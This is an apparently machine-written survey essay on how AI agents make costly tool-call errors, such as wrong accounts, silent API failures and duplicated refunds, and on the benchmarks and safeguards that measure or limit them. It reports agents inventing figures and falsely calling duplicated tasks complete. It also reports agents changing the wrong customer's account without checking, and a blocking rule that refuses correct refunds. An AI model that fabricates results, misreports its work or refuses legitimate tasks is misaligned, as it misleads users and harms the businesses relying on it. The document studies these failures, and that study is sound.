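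Reversing a change can also harm other people. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy returned the file to exactly how it was before the agent's mistake, but erased edits that someone else had made since.

A wrong identifier can affect someone who had nothing to do with the request. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The benchmark's own look-up function returns only the first match. When that was the other customer, 13 models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning the account first. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

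These are value errors. The researchers compared four versions of the look-up, with a simulated customer who knew their own street address:

| What the look-up returns | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with partly hidden addresses | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
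| Nothing until the customer gives the right street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

The first three rows average over both orders in which the two customers could appear. With only one matching customer, the models completed 66.0% of tasks, so the street check barely reduced completion. The check's two zeros follow from its design, provided that the customer is honest. Hiding the addresses gave less protection than the table suggests, because agents often read out the other customer's street name when asking which account was meant. Since the researchers created the duplicate names on purpose, the figures don't show how often real shops have this problem.

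### Errors that nobody notices

The service's response largely determines whether anyone notices a wrong call. In *SilentProbe* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues sent deliberately altered calls to live search services from 27 companies. One service, which finds people by job and company size, uses the value `vp` for vice presidents. A search with `vp` found 28,417 people, but the same search with `vice_president` returned no results and no error. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

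All 111 wrong values produced an error when the schema stated the rule in a form that software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only the description stated it. Part of this difference comes from the test setup, because 110 of the 111 errors came from the schema validator of Monid, a gateway that all the calls passed through. The 44 silent failures are more informative, because those calls reached the companies' own software, which returned no error either. The researchers are affiliated with Monid.

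The models rarely treated an empty result as a sign of a wrong call. In 94 conversations that ended with no results, they tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. They told the user that no matching records existed in 41% of cases and made up a figure in 12%. For the parameter that caused these failures, listing the accepted values in the schema cut silent failures from 88 of 88 calls to none of 89.

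These services only returned information. A service that ignored a filter in the same way when cancelling orders could cancel every order it had.

### Benchmarks that weigh errors

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the clearest attempt to include severity in a score. They ran 15 models five times each on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. A language model then checked each run for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong transaction amounts, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. Each violation counts as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high severity (1.0), and a task takes the weight of its worst one:

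```
safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation)
             × (average severity of those tasks)
```

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models. The newest models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare.

This score would differ between the two models in the refund example. The first would score 1, assuming a rejected call breaks no rule. The second would score 0.975 if the judge rated each overpayment medium, or 0.95 if it rated each high.

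But the highest weight is only four times the lowest. One serious violation in 100 tasks gives a score of 0.99, and so do four minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that an average doesn't hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average and can hide them too. Their separate counts of low-, medium- and high-severity violations are more useful to a shop that can tolerate small mistakes but not large ones.

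*ContractBench* (2026) assigns a weight to each kind of failure, such as −0.8 for a wrong value, −0.7 for a missing constraint and −0.5 for hitting a rate limit. The weights determine which label to report when a run has several faults, and which hint to give the model before a retry. They aren't meant to measure how much harm a failure would do on a real service, and they would measure it poorly, because the harm from a wrong value depends on what the value is.

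*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates the harm from actions that an attacker has tricked an agent into taking, and its ratings take some of the call's contents into account. The scale starts at 0 for functions that only read data. Sending an email is level 3 or 4, depending on whether a recipient is outside the organisation, and sharing a file is level 5. The same idea could work for mistakes that don't involve an attacker, but a shop would also need to include the amount of money.

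### Asking before acting

If a customer writes "Refund part of order 8812", the model should ask how much. *iPrefBench* measures how well agents do this with two figures:

```
recall    = needed facts that the agent obtained by asking
            / all facts that only the user could supply

precision = needed facts that the agent obtained by asking
            / all pieces of information that it asked for
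```

Suppose 20 of the shop's requests each lack one such fact. The model asks 30 questions and obtains 15 of the missing facts. Its recall is 75%, so it guessed or gave up in five cases. Its precision is 50%, so half its questions needlessly bothered the user. In *iPrefBench* (2026), agents phrased their questions almost perfectly but often failed to recognise when they needed to ask.

Other benchmarks separately measure whether an agent asks for missing information and how efficiently it asks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) deliberately withholds parameters and gives the lowest of five scores to an agent that makes calls without asking for the missing ones. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) records the number of turns, the amount of text generated and the share of questions that don't address a real ambiguity.

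Making an agent ask more questions doesn't necessarily help. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's normal behaviour with runs in which it had to ask at least one question, on 296 tasks with varied user personas. With that requirement, the average run grew from 28.1 to 37.6 steps, while task completion went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they told models to do only what the user's words authorised. In one test, a search reported two matching records but showed only one. 36 older models acted anyway in 54% of runs without the instruction and 9% with it. But most of the models became much less likely to act when only one record matched and there was no need to ask.

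When the search showed both records, only six of the 36 models acted without asking in more than half of their runs, compared with 23 when it gave only the number. The newest Claude and GPT models looked up the second record on their own and never acted without asking.

### Showing the user the call

Clarifying questions only help with errors that the model detects, but a user may spot others in the finished call. In *Natural Language Interfaces with Fine-Grained User Interaction* (2018), Su, Awadallah and colleagues tested this with the email and calendar searches from their earlier work. Their interface translated each parameter into a short phrase, such as "is not read". The user could remove a parameter, choose another value for it from a menu, or add one that the model had missed.

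Adding a parameter was the most useful correction, because 87% of the model's wrong email searches were missing one and fewer than 10% had a wrong value. In a simulation, a single correction raised accuracy from 60% to 92% for email and from 45% to 92% for calendars.

Twenty people then did ten tasks each, half with this interface and half with an ordinary one that only let them reword the request:

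| Average per task | Ordinary | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, all tasks | 5.10 | 3.73 |
| Time, all tasks | 92.83 | 35.54 |
| Time, successful tasks | 84.08 | 29.81 |

The paper's table gives no unit for time, though seconds seem likely. Seventeen of the 20 participants preferred the interactive version.

Su and colleagues also report that the interactive interface led to more successful tasks, but their own averages suggest the opposite. Each overall average is a weighted mean of the averages for successful and failed tasks, so the success rate can be calculated from the three. The averages for time and for actions both imply a success rate of 75% with the ordinary interface and 67% with the interactive one. The saving in time is therefore better supported than the gain in success.

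Participants learned whether each search result was correct and could search again, but a refund has to be checked before it goes out. The display would also have to state what happens when a parameter is missing, such as "Amount: not given, so the whole $400", because a list of only the parameters in the call would not show the most expensive mistake. A customer might be happy to confirm a refund that is too large, so the shop would need to ask its own staff to confirm it.

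Each check takes somebody's time. In the example of the 100 refunds, checking every call would prevent at most $1,730 in overpayments, or $17.30 per check. Checking only the five calls without an amount would prevent the same loss. A real shop would also owe some customers full refunds, so some of those checks would be unnecessary.

In longer tasks, users can check the work partway through as well as at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time, including the time to find an error and redo the work. In a study with 48 people, these intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model treats an error as lost time, which suits work that can be redone. Steps that can't simply be redone, such as sending a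 refund, need a check beforehand, however long the task is.

### Labels, dry runs and blocks

Software that asks for confirmation only before risky calls must be able to identify them. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's author label it as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning it interacts with people or systems outside the service. Under the protocol, applications should not trust these labels unless they trust the source.

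Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels of 481 tools with their own classes and found 118 differences. If an application required approval for any change that couldn't be exactly undone, relying on the labels would skip approval for 20 tools that need it under Waghmare and Sufi's classes and require it for 41 that don't. Sufi's review showed that these classes are debatable too. More basically, a label describes the tool, so refunds of $54 and $54,000 carry the same one.

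Approvals add up quickly. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and counted how often different rules would have interrupted them. They also counted how many of 29 harmful actions, which attackers had induced in other runs, each rule would have stopped:

| When the software asks | Interruptions in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity calls | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
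| Before any call that changes data | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| By reversibility class, and before any call that could send out data the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The elaborate rule stopped more attacks but didn't reduce the interruptions, which came to about 1.6 per run. The test involved attacks, so the right-hand column is of little use for judging accidental errors.

In a dry run, the service reports what a call would do without doing it. For the refund, it might return "would refund $400", which the software or a person could compare with the customer's message. This takes one extra call and works only if the service supports it. The evidence for dry runs is thin. Waghmare and Sufi tried two previews of file edits and confirmed that the files didn't change, but this doesn't show how many errors the previews would catch.

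Software can also refuse risky calls. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each proposed change from 0 to 1 by how well it can be undone. A change with an exact inverse can score up to 1, one that can be compensated for, but with some loss, scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. POLAR blocks any change that scores below 0.80.

The method doesn't check whether a call matches the request, so it blocks correct calls as well as wrong ones. On τ²-Bench, task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and service. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. Retail work includes actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunds, and a rule that refuses those actions will also refuse many correct refunds.

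### Calls that run twice

On a live service, a refund can also go wrong when the function, parameters and values are all correct. If a tool makes a change but responds too late, the software records a failure and repeats the call, and the tool makes the same change again. In Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026), Vishnuvardhan Reddy Kaithapuram, who builds agents at Amazon Advertising, says this kind of failure has taken up the most of his time. Comparing either call with a reference would not reveal the second change, which would appear only in the records.

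The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with the request. If the shop receives a second refund request with the same key, it returns the first result without refunding the money again.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services that sometimes lost, delayed or repeated requests. When a service had made the change but its confirmation was lost, the best models almost always looked up what had happened, and they duplicated the change in only 0.5% of cases. When the original request was delayed, the look-up found nothing, so the models tried again, and both requests took effect in 56% of cases. Across all nine models, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

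Letting every function that changes data accept a key reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The alternative is to wait before trying again. Li compared the two with delays of between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Method | Task done, with no duplicates | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
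| Keys available | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys attached automatically | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Using keys was faster and safer than waiting. The remaining duplicates came from models that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

The key also has to stay the same for every retry of an action and differ for each new action. A new random key for every attempt gives no protection, because each retry looks like a new request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. A retry in the next block would presumably get a new key and pay the customer twice, while two genuine $54 refunds with identical contents in the same block would count as one. Kaithapuram instead gives each planned step its own identifier and keeps it through every retry.

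A schema can make protection against repeated calls optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout service whose ordinary web interface requires a key for every change. The Model Context Protocol version has a field for the key but doesn't require it. A call without the key is still valid under the schema, and in the paper's formal model, repeating that call can repeat both the payment and the order.
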